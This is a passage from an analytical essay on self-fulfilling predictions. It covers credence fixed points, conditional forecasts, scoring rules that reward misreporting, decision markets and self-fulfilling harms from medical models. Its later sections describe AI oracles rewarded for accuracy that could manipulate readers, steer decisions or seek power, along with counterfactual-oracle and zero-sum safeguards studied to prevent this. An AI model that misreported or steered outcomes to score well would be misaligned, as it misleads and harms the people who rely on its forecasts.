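Bob's evidence seems to permit any credence, which is odd if beliefs must fit the evidence. His case looks like a counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis, the claim that a given body of evidence makes only one state of belief rational. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva discuss a similar case by Morten Dahlback, in which a demon who never lies asks you to predict a coin toss, reads your mind, and makes the coin land as you believe it will.

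A defender of uniqueness can answer that Bob's evidence changes with his credence. Konek and Levinstein assume that people can tell what their own credences are. A Bob who is 70% confident therefore has evidence that his chance is 70%, and a Bob who is 20% confident has evidence that it is 20%. Each has the only credence that fits his evidence. This technically preserves uniqueness, but it doesn't help a Bob who has not yet made up his mind. He knows what each credence would lead to, but his evidence doesn't favor one over another.

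The philosopher David Velleman used this gap to explain why people seem free when they decide what to do. As Holton describes Velleman's account in *Free Will XV*, an intention is a belief that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. If you can correctly believe either that you will go to the party or that you will stay at home, whichever you believe will turn out to be true. Your evidence leaves both options open, so you settle the matter by deciding.

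In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes groups Velleman's account with those of Joyce and Jenann Ismael. All three treat decisions as beliefs that an agent can be justified in forming even though the evidence doesn't determine which one to form. Velleman takes these beliefs to be about acts, while Joyce and Ismael take them to be about the decisions themselves. Fernandes argues that such accounts face problems.

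In a case from Gregory Antill, which Tal and Silva also discuss, a billionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You know that the belief would be true if you had it. But this supports only a conditional claim, so before you have the belief, it gives you no more reason to think that you will be rich than that you won't. You have a good reason to want the belief, and it will be well supported once you have it, but the evidence alone can't lead you to form it.

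Velleman's idea therefore suits Bob better if he is deciding whether to jump than if he is trying to find out whether he will land safely. Nobody expects evidence to tell him whether to jump. But when he tries to find out whether he will land safely, he is looking for a fact that his credence should match, and there is no such fact until he has a credence.

### When no credence fits

Konek and Levinstein also consider a harsher version of Promotion, in which Alice is certain to get the promotion if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise. If her credence is below 1/2, she should then be sure she will succeed, and if it is 1/2 or more, she should be sure she will fail. No credence is a fixed point, for the same reason that no forecast was correct in the epidemic example.

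A rule that counts the effects of a belief still favors a credence of exactly 1/2, just as the Brier rule favored a 50% forecast of the epidemic. But if Alice has that credence, she knows that she won't get the promotion, so her evidence supports a credence of zero.

Konek and Levinstein compare this case to one from Michael Caie's 2013 article "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence", which challenged the rule that credences must obey the laws of probability. The harsher Promotion shows how accuracy could count against that rule. Suppose we penalize Alice separately for her credence that she will get the promotion and her credence that she won't. If the two must add up to 1, the lowest total penalty is 0.5, at 1/2 each. If she instead gives 1/2 to getting the promotion and 1 to not getting it, her credences add up to 1.5, but the second is exactly right and the total penalty falls to 0.25.

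This argument also counts the effects of a belief. Alice gains by keeping her first credence at 1/2, because a lower one would get her promoted. With the facts held fixed, she would prefer a credence of 0 in getting the promotion and 1 in not getting it, which is coherent. She can't keep those credences, because having them would make them false. The example therefore gives a reason to accept incoherence only if one already accepts that beliefs should be chosen for their results.

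Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, but they blame her situation rather than the standard of rationality. They say that the same can happen with ordinary preferences. Suppose Betsy can press one of two buttons, and sensors read her preferences. The button she prefers deposits $50 in her bank account, and the other deposits $100. If she has no preference, one deposits $10 and the other nothing. Any attitude she takes gives her a reason to have a different one.

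Another response is to have no opinion. Tal and Silva discuss a case in which Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", which is false if he believes it and true if he doesn't. Earl Conee argued that Galileo should withhold judgment, because it is never rational to believe something when one knows that believing it will make it false. The drawback is that Galileo then has conclusive evidence for a sentence he must not believe. Tal and Silva also consider a matching view of self-fulfilling beliefs, in which one first adopts the attitude that the evidence supports and then moves to a stable one. They object that if a theory may require attitudes that people must give up at once, one might as well keep the simpler rule of always following the evidence.

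Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, also recommends suspending judgment when a person's credence in a claim is itself evidence about that claim. For Alice, suspending judgment differs from having a credence of 1/2, which would still lose her the promotion. Whether it helps depends on how her boss treats people with no credence. If he promotes everyone who isn't at least 50% confident, Alice can work out that she will get the promotion, which puts her in Galileo's position.

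The dilemma also depends on Alice knowing her own credence precisely. If she can't tell whether it is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and thinks the two equally likely, then as far as she knows she has an even chance of promotion, and a credence of about 1/2 fits that evidence. Uncertainty about one's own credence has the same effect here as a forecaster's uncertainty about when officials will act.

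### Believing one number and publishing another

Unlike Alice, the forecaster in the first election example can publish 65% and privately believe the resulting 61.25%, because the private credence doesn't change the chance any further. Publishing 65% may mislead readers, but the private belief isn't irrational.

Someone whose belief itself changes the facts can't separate her credence from her estimate of the resulting chance. With the milder boss, the credence with the best expected accuracy is 57.5%, which gives Alice a 61.25% chance of promotion. If she knows her own credence and how her boss reacts, she knows the chance is 61.25%, and accepting that estimate changes her credence. She can stay at 57.5% only by failing to notice the chance or ignoring it. A forecaster can publish a score-maximizing report without self-deception, which is one reason accuracy payments are a more practical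 danger for reports than for beliefs.

The difference is greatest when there is no fixed point. In the epidemic example, every published forecast is wrong, but the forecaster can still privately be certain, and right, about whether the wave will come. In the harsher Promotion, Alice has no well-supported credence because she can't hide what she thinks. If she learned to hide it, she could appear certain of failure while being privately certain of success, and she would be right.

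## Can one ask for a forecast that does not affect its own accuracy?

In the epidemic example, no published forecast is correct, partly because of the question the forecaster is answering. The chance of a wave depends on whether officials impose social distancing, which depends on the forecast. The forecaster could instead give two probabilities, one for a wave if officials impose distancing and one for a wave if they don't.

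### One forecast for each reaction

A set of predictions like this, one for each way people might react, is a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. The panel doesn't have to predict which scenario governments will bring about, or how its own reports will affect their choice.

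In the epidemic, distancing always prevents the wave, so the correct conditional forecast is a 0% chance of a wave with distancing and a 100% chance without it. Officials who want to avoid a wave compare the two numbers and impose distancing, and no wave comes. The forecast helped cause this result, but both numbers are still correct.

This works because the forecast influences the wave only through the officials' decision. Write F for the forecast, A for the reaction and Y for the outcome. Once A is known, F makes no further difference:

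P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A).

For each reaction, the response function is flat, and a flat response function has exactly one fixed point.

A flat response also makes learning easier. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who fits a conditional forecast to observed results needs only one round of retraining, provided that every possible reaction sometimes occurs. This condition fails if officials impose distancing every time, because then nobody collects data on what happens without it.

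Because of the same gap, people in the epidemic can compare the 0% with what happens, but they never find out whether the 100% was right. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every reaction that can still occur after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right for those that can no longer occur.

### When conditioning is not enough

Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 1 states exactly when this method is sure to work. Suppose one knows only the causal graph of a situation, which shows what can influence what but not how strongly or in which direction. A correct conditional forecast exists in every situation that fits the graph if and only if A "d-separates" F from Y. For a published forecast, this requires two things:

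- Every causal path from the forecast to the outcome passes through A.
- No factor outside A influences both A and the outcome.

The same condition is necessary and sufficient for P(Y | A) to be independent of the forecast in every such situation. The theorem is about what the graph guarantees, so a particular case that fails the test may still have a correct forecast, as the election does without any conditioning.

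The first requirement fails if people react in ways that the forecast doesn't list. Suppose the forecast for the case without distancing is r, and some people voluntarily stay at home when r is high, so that the chance of a wave in that case is 1 − 0.2r. The correct forecast is then 83⅓%, which is again a fixed point, with the same incentive problems. If everyone instead stayed at home whenever r was above 50%, and this prevented the wave, the case without distancing would have no correct forecast. The proof of Theorem 1 builds a counterexample of this kind for any graph with a path that bypasses A.

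The second requirement is easier to overlook. The chance of a wave given distancing can depend on the forecast even if the forecast acts only through distancing. Suppose half of all epidemics are severe, and officials can tell which ones from hospital data that the forecaster lacks. With distancing, a wave follows 40% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones. If an alarming forecast leads officials to impose distancing in every epidemic, a wave follows distancing 25% of the time. If a calmer forecast leads them to impose it only in severe epidemics, a wave follows distancing 40% of the time.

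One could ask what would happen if officials imposed distancing regardless of the hospital data, and the answer would be 25% either way. But after a calm forecast, the recorded cases would show 40%, so a payer who scored forecasts against those records would penalize the right answer.

Some forecasts can set off too many reactions to list. An election forecast can affect donors, volunteers and millions of voters, and even twenty yes-or-no reactions have more than a million combinations. Choosing a reaction closer to the outcome shortens the list but can make the forecast useless. For example, if A is the number of votes each candidate receives, the forecaster can correctly say that the candidate with more votes will win, but this doesn't help anyone predict who that will be.

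Conditional forecasts therefore suit cases where a few identifiable people choose among a few options. For epidemics, Boeken and colleagues mention another approach, from a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland. The study used only short-term forecasts, so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result.

### Lying about the option that nobody takes

Paying for accuracy may not elicit a correct conditional forecast, even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A firm must choose between two projects, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. The firm asks a forecaster for both chances, picks the project with the higher forecast, and charges the forecaster the Brier penalty for that project's forecast.

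| Forecast for first project | Forecast for second project | Firm's choice | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | first | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | second | 0.19 |

The forecaster does better by understating the first project's chance of success. The firm then picks the second project, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster's number for it is exactly right. The false 20% does not count against the forecaster, because the firm never tries the first project. The firm's chance of success falls by half, but the forecaster looks accurate in the firm's records.

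With the Brier penalty, this lie lowers the forecaster's expected penalty when the better option has the less predictable result. If the two chances were 90% and 60%, steering the firm to the worse project would raise the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.24.

In medicine, the same incentive could lead to deaths. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care lowers to 20%. The unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. A single unconditional forecast scores best at exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care. Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive to misreport, because the forecaster scores best by correctly predicting 90% without extra care and falsely predicting more than 90% with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the expected Brier penalty is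 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts that would have saved most of the patients.

Markets can have this problem too. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast the result of each option before the decision-maker picks one. The market then cancels trades on the other options. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can therefore distort those prices without losing money.

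Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader could profit from this. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last trader knows that wind's figure is right but solar's chance is only one third. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses.

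If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an expected one ninth of a point on the Brier scale for the correction. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

### A public that rewards a false number

So far, the forecast for the option that people actually choose has been correct. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility result, their Theorem 2, shows that even this can fail. It covers ordinary scoring rules, which pay according to the outcome and the forecast for the reaction that occurred. Write S(p, q) for the expected reward when the forecast is p and the true chance is q. Suppose there are chances a and b, and a false forecast c for the second, with

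S(a, a) < S(c, b) < S(b, b).

A slightly wrong forecast of an easy event then scores higher than a correct forecast of a hard one. For any such rule, the forecaster does better in some situations by being wrong about the reaction that occurs, even though the outcome given each reaction doesn't depend on the forecast.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance after the public's first possible reaction and a 10% chance after its second, and the public chooses the second only if the forecast is exactly 20%. Under the Brier rule, a correct forecast of 50% leads to the first reaction and an expected penalty of 0.25. A false forecast of 20% leads to the second reaction and a lower expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Boeken and colleagues extend the proof to publics that choose every reaction with some positive probability, so randomness alone doesn't remove the problem.

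The theorem rules out a scoring rule that works for every public, including strange ones that do one thing when told 20% and another when told 10% or 30%. But a payer often knows something about how its public will respond. A firm that always picks the project with the best forecast, for example, can design the payments around that fact. Divergence scoring also avoids the theorem, if the payer has enough independent cases to use it.

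### Paying the forecaster in shares

The simplest way to align the forecaster's interests with the firm's is to pay for success. If the firm pays €100 when the project succeeds, the forecaster expects €50 from the first project and €25 from the second, and has no reason to steer the firm toward the worse one. But the payment is the same whether the forecaster gives the first project a 50% chance or a 90% chance, so it doesn't reward accuracy.

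Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, solve this by offering the expert more shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays €1 if the chosen project succeeds. The expert buys shares until the next one costs more than it is worth, so the last price paid reveals the expert's estimate. One such price schedule gives a reward of

2py − p²,

where p is the forecast for the chosen project and y is 1 if it succeeds. With an honest forecast, the expected reward is the square of the project's chance of success, which is 0.25 for the first project and 0.0625 for the second. The expert therefore wants the firm to take the better project and also wants to report its chance correctly.

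This reward equals the Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 for success. The same kind of bonus gave the newspaper a reason to cause a bank run, but it is harmless here because the firm wants the event to happen.

Its limits appear when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a bold project is equally likely to earn €1 million or nothing, while a safe project earns €450,000 for certain. A firm that cares only about expected earnings should choose the bold project, which earns €500,000 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if payments never give the expert a reason to recommend a worse project, they can strictly reward honesty only about which project is best and how much it is expected to earn. The expert then gains nothing by revealing that the €500,000 average comes from equal chances of €1 million and nothing. Any extra reward for describing the full range of outcomes could lead the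 expert to favor a more predictable project over a more profitable one.

Boeken and colleagues show that a small extra reward for accuracy is safe if the firm knows how far apart the options are. Suppose the firm's possible gains are scaled from 0 to 1, and any two options differ in expected gain by more than Δ. The firm can then pay the gain itself plus Δ times any strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward is at most Δ, so even a perfect score can't make up for choosing a worse option.

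If €1 million counts as 1, the expected values of the projects in the example differ by 0.05. An honest forecast has an expected quadratic accuracy score of 0.75 for the bold project and 1 for the safe one. If the firm gives accuracy a weight of 0.04, the expert expects 0.53 from the bold project and 0.49 from the safe one. If the weight is 0.3, the expert expects 0.725 from the bold project and 0.75 from the safe one, and will steer the firm to the safe project.

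Boeken and colleagues think a payer might know such a gap when deciding whether to take a big risk, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign. When the options may be nearly equal, the payer has to put so little weight on accuracy that the forecaster has little reason to be careful.

All these schemes require the payer to put a value on every outcome. This is easy enough for a firm that wants money, but harder for a hospital or a government. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that payment by results can fail if an outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or their ability to report them honestly.

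### Choosing at random

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues keep ordinary scoring rules but have the decision-maker choose partly at random. Every option must have a positive probability of being chosen, and the payer divides the forecaster's score by that probability for the chosen option.

Suppose the firm takes the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Without the division, the forecaster still scores better by lying. Honest forecasts have an expected Brier penalty of 0.244, while a false forecast of 20% for the first project lowers it to 0.203, because the firm then usually takes the project that is easier to forecast.

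The division multiplies penalties for the unlikely project by ten and those for the likely one by 10/9. Each project then contributes its full expected penalty, however likely the firm is to choose it. Honest forecasts have a total expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. The false 20% forecast raises the total to 0.5275 because its squared error of 0.09 now counts in full.

In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones unless the assistant gives those more weight.

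This scheme elicits honest forecasts for every option, which shares can't do. But Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. So a hospital would sometimes have to withhold care from patients who needed it, and a manager would sometimes have to hire the slower of two developers. The researchers say that nobody would believe a promise to do that.

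The decision-maker can make bad choices rare, but then the payments become very large. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, the payer multiplies its score by a thousand. Suppose the largest unweighted payment for any option is €1,000 and the budget is €20,000. Every option then needs a probability of at least 5%, so with ten options the decision-maker can choose the best one at most 55% of the time. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this financial risk to a third party, but the scheme does not help a patient who is randomly assigned the wrong treatment.

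The payer also has to know the exact selection probabilities. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimated probabilities could preserve the incentive.

### Forecasters who compete

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, has at least two forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so these differences always add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes an option that is easier to predict, everyone's accuracy improves together, so nobody gains from the change.

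The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. Hudson's main rule is to believe the most favorable forecast for each option and then choose the option that looks best. An earlier version of the paper calls this rule "optimistic". Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both know that the firm's projects have success chances of 50% and 25%.

| Ann's forecasts | Ben's forecasts | Firm's choice | Ann's expected score |
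|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | first | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | first | −0.09 |
| 50%, 80% | 50%, 25% | second | −0.30 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | second | 0 |

If Ann alone understates the first project's chance, the firm believes Ben and takes that project, and Ann loses. If she alone exaggerates the second project's chance, the firm takes that one, but Ben's forecast is more accurate, so she loses again. In the last row, both tell the lie that worked for a lone forecaster. This outcome isn't stable, because either of them could gain 0.09 at the other's expense by reporting 50% for the first project, which would lead the firm to choose it.

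Hudson's theorem generalizes this example. If two or more forecasters all know the true chances, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option and all the forecasters report the true chance for that option. The decision-maker doesn't have to put a number on each outcome or take a bad option at random. In the intensive care example, a forecaster who falsely claimed that extra care was useless would lose to a rival who predicted a 20% chance of dying.

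Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with the zero-sum form can achieve this. An ordinary accuracy target is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

The scheme still gives only weak incentives for honesty about options that nobody takes, though a very bad forecast about one of them gives a rival a chance to profit. A decision-maker could encourage honest forecasts of every option by always picking one on which the forecasters disagree, but then even small random errors would determine the choice. A better method is to choose at random among only the acceptable options. With competing forecasters, this gives strict incentives for honesty about those options, and the catastrophic ones are never chosen.

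A decision-maker can choose from a long list of options with relatively few comparisons. Suppose someone choosing lunch asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecaster can still influence the meal by predicting that they won't enjoy it, which may lead them to order something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list much longer. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can split the list in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat with that half, so a list of 1,024 dishes takes ten comparisons.

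The weakest assumption is that all the forecasters know the same truth. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that the first project has a 50% chance of success. The second has a 40% chance, but Ben believes it can't succeed. If Ann is honest, the firm takes the first project and she scores zero. If she claims 51% for the second project, the firm takes that one instead. Her squared error is 0.012 and Ben's is 0.16, so she expects to gain about 0.15 by steering the firm to the worse project. Like the energy trader, she profits most where a rival is most mistaken.

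A result from Oesterheld and Conitzer suggests that this flaw is hard to repair. They show that when each expert might privately learn something that overturns what the others have said, no scheme that lets an expert gain from the project's failure can guarantee honest recommendations. A zero-sum scheme does let an expert gain this way, because the more pessimistic forecaster wins when the project fails. Competition also won't keep forecasters honest if they share an outside interest in the worse project. If both understate the better one, their scores still add up to zero, so lying doesn't lower their combined score.

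Hudson tested the scheme on small simulated problems with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favoring those with better predicted outcomes. Hudson deliberately rewarded the models during training for influencing this choice.

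Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising, whether a model competed against an identical copy or random changes to the network made the two competitors disagree.

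In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a method similar to the stop-gradient, which removed the influence from the training calculation. Competition between slightly different versions removed the steering faster and more completely. The main pattern held under the Brier rule and with more than two competitors.

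The tests support the scheme for copies of one model that differ by small random errors. They do not cover competitors with different sources of information, where Ann's lie would benefit her.

### Scoring forecasts only when nobody reads them

A more direct way to stop forecasters from profiting by their influence is to score only forecasts that have none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for AI systems that answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

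1. The system produces a forecast.
2. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic process later compares it with the outcome and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the system's task ends with no reward, and only then do people see the forecast.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In those cases the answer can't affect the event, so the ordinary argument for proper scoring rules applies again. The best report is the chance of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried mainly that a system might manipulate its readers into giving it more power. Such manipulation would earn this system no reward, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic process.

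In the first election example, the system would honestly report 50%, the candidate's chance without a forecast, and publication would make that number wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The fixed point for this company is 10.5, far from both numbers, and training did not push the network toward it. During training, the error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts.

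For warnings, this kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prevent what they predict. In the epidemic example, if officials would do nothing without a forecast, the system would predict a wave with certainty. Officials who read this would impose distancing, and the wave would not come. They should read the forecast as describing what would happen if they never saw it.

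The method has practical drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden forecasts, so if it hides one in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 results. People must also do without the hidden answers. If they respond to a hidden forecast by putting the same question to a second system, the first system may predict what will happen once people read the second forecast. Some questions, such as whether a treatment will work, need a real test even when the answer stays hidden, because otherwise there is no outcome to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides the answer only inside the model that the system uses for planning. People then don't have to give up any real answers, but the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how well that model describes a world without them.

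The same rule could apply to conditional forecasts. Suppose the intensive care unit hides one forecast in a hundred, and doctors choose those patients' treatment without seeing it. The forecaster can't influence these decisions, so the unit can score the forecast for whichever treatment each patient receives. Honest forecasts then score best for both treatments, as long as doctors sometimes choose each one. But if doctors give extra care mainly to the sickest patients, an honest forecast may show a higher death rate with extra care than without it. A reader who thought the care caused this difference would withhold it from people it could save.

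## Is a correct prediction good enough when it helps choose the outcome?

An honest forecast can still lead doctors to withhold care that would have saved lives, so people want more from a forecast than honesty. Besides being correct, a forecast can be informative, meaning it leaves little doubt about what will happen, and it can lead to a good or bad outcome. People don't expect weather forecasters to produce good weather, because forecasts don't affect the weather. But a newspaper that forecasts a bank run affects whether the run happens.

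For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, these qualities come apart:

| Published forecast | Correct? | Chance of the less likely result | Runs at 100 such banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no, 8 points too low | 8% | 8 |
| 10% | yes | 10% | 10 |
| 60% | yes | 40% | 60 |
| 90% | yes | 10% | 90 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally correct and equally informative, but the higher one leads to 80 more runs. The forecast of 0% is false, yet it leads to the fewest runs.

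### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can pass calibration tests without telling anyone anything useful. Perdomo gives the example of an event that is always one percentage point more or less likely than the forecast. A forecaster can pass the tests in this case by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number. Perdomo remarks that the outcomes look as if they were drawn at random from the forecaster's own probabilities, so an observer might think the forecasts have no influence.

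But the forecasts stay at about 50% whether or not the event happens, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected Brier penalty is about 0.25, the worst possible here, compared with 0.01 for always publishing 0% or 100%.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. The example is a better argument against relying on calibration than for steering. A constant forecast of 0% doesn't explain any variation either. Its penalty is low because it makes the event only 1% likely. A constant forecast of 100% has the same low penalty and makes the event 99% likely. If the event is a death, the choice between these forecasts matters far more than their accuracy, but the penalty gives no reason to prefer either.

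### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often use models that predict how patients will fare. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how an accurate model can do harm. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast their tumors grow. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping.

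To put invented numbers on this, suppose the hospital has 100 patients of each kind and treats those whose forecast is above 60%.

| Tumor | Forecast survival | Survivors if the hospital treats everyone | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50 | 30 |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model now looks better on a popular measure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse forecast now die even more often.

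Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once doctors use it. This is looser than requiring a fixed point. Under the new rule, the 50% forecast is 20 points too high, and a calibration check would reveal the error. They also prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either patients get the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to those who gained or lost it.

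However, this protection disappears if the hospital retrains the model on the new records. The forecast for fast-growing tumors then becomes 30%, which is still below the cutoff, so these patients still get no radiotherapy and 30% of them survive. The forecast is now a fixed point, so it will prove correct in later checks, and the extra deaths will continue.

If the cutoff were 40% instead, fast-growing tumors would have two correct forecasts. A forecast of 50% leads to treatment and 50% survival, while a forecast of 30% leads to no treatment and 30% survival. The expected Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.21 respectively, so rewarding accuracy would favor the forecast that leads to more deaths.

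A model can also do good and look worse as a result. Suppose doctors start giving a heart drug to 100 high-risk people, which lowers their chance of a heart attack from 40% to 15%. Another 100 people have a 10% chance throughout. The expected number of heart attacks falls from 50 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

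Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance. They recommend randomized trials that compare how patients fare when their caregivers do and don't have access to the model. They also recommend models that make a kind of conditional forecast, predicting what each treatment would achieve. Their theorems cover only a simple case, with two kinds of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. But the same danger arises whenever doctors take a poor forecast as a sign that treatment won't help.

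Such mistakes can also be impossible to detect afterwards. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) considers two coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support after forecasting a poor outcome. The first would have died anyway, but the second would have survived without severe disability. Both die, so both forecasts come true, and the doctors get no sign that the second forecast was a mistake.

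*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improved enough to save many of them, the hospital might not notice, because it no longer gives such patients ECMO. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This works only if there are enough such patients.

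### Who should choose among correct forecasts?

In the cancer example with two correct forecasts, the hospital should clearly use 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise suggest that an AI predictor should ideally choose good fixed points over bad ones, if good ones exist. For the bank, this means publishing 10%, which is no less accurate than the other correct forecast.

But the newspaper then decides what counts as good. If a bank is lending recklessly, an early run might hurt its depositors but save taxpayers from a larger bill later, and nobody elected the newspaper to weigh these interests. A newspaper that cared only about preventing runs would publish about 1% instead of the fixed point of 10%, because that would lower the chance of a run to 8.1%. Publishing the correct forecast therefore leads to about two more runs per 100 banks. But if depositors found out that the newspaper was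 understating the danger, they might stop trusting it, and its next forecast might not calm anyone.

An arbitrary rule would take this power away from the newspaper. For example, the newspaper could start with a random number and revise it until the forecast stops changing. If every starting point from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the forecast ends at 10% six times in ten and at 90% four times in ten, so about 42 of 100 banks suffer runs. The newspaper can truthfully say that it took no side, but it could have prevented 32 of those runs by always forecasting 10%, which would also have been correct. And the rule is neutral only if nobody picks the starting point to get a particular result.

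The fixed point can be very far from the chance of a run without a forecast, so starting there doesn't necessarily tie the forecast to what would have happened anyway, even if it seems less arbitrary. In Stuart Armstrong's essay *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), a donor has written a check for £1 million and asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, so the only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The amount on the original check makes no difference in either case.

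The newspaper could also publish all three fixed points, or the whole response function, and let its readers choose. This hides nothing from them, and it works well if the audience can make a single decision. Doctors who see that both 30% and 50% are correct for fast-growing tumors will realize that the difference comes from their own treatment.

Depositors can't easily decide together. Each has to guess what the others will do, and one who considers the three numbers equally likely will put the chance of a run at 53%. Depositors would also react to the list itself, and the function f doesn't give the chance of a run after they have read three numbers, because it describes what they do after reading one. A bank regulator could choose a number for them and have the newspaper publish it. This would give the decision to someone more accountable, but depositors still wouldn't be making it.

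Finally, the newspaper could publish nothing. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 5%, silence is better than any of the correct forecasts. If that chance is 70%, silence leads to 60 more runs per 100 banks than publishing a forecast of 10%. Silence also influences the result, so the newspaper needs to know what would happen without a forecast before calling silence the cautious choice.

There are reasons to consider withholding a forecast. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* warns that after a forecast of violence, rebels may move elsewhere and governments may use more force. But ignoring forecasts can also do harm. Mertens notes that doctors who continue life support despite a poor prognosis may impose a heavy burden on the patient and use resources that others need. And if the newspaper withholds only alarming forecasts, depositors will learn to treat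 a missing forecast as a warning.

### AI systems that only answer questions

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that rewarding an oracle AI for accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable through its answers, so it may be unsafe even though it only makes predictions and can't act on them. For example, a widely trusted system that predicts stock prices could move them. In the bank case, a newspaper paid by the Brier rule does best by announcing that a run is certain, which shows how harmful this incentive can be. An AI system in the newspaper's place would have the same incentive, even if it gained nothing from the run itself.

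Armstrong's worry also applies to systems that don't try to influence anything. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the prediction comes true. If the AI had answered $10 million, the owner might have staked everything on the one project that could earn that much.

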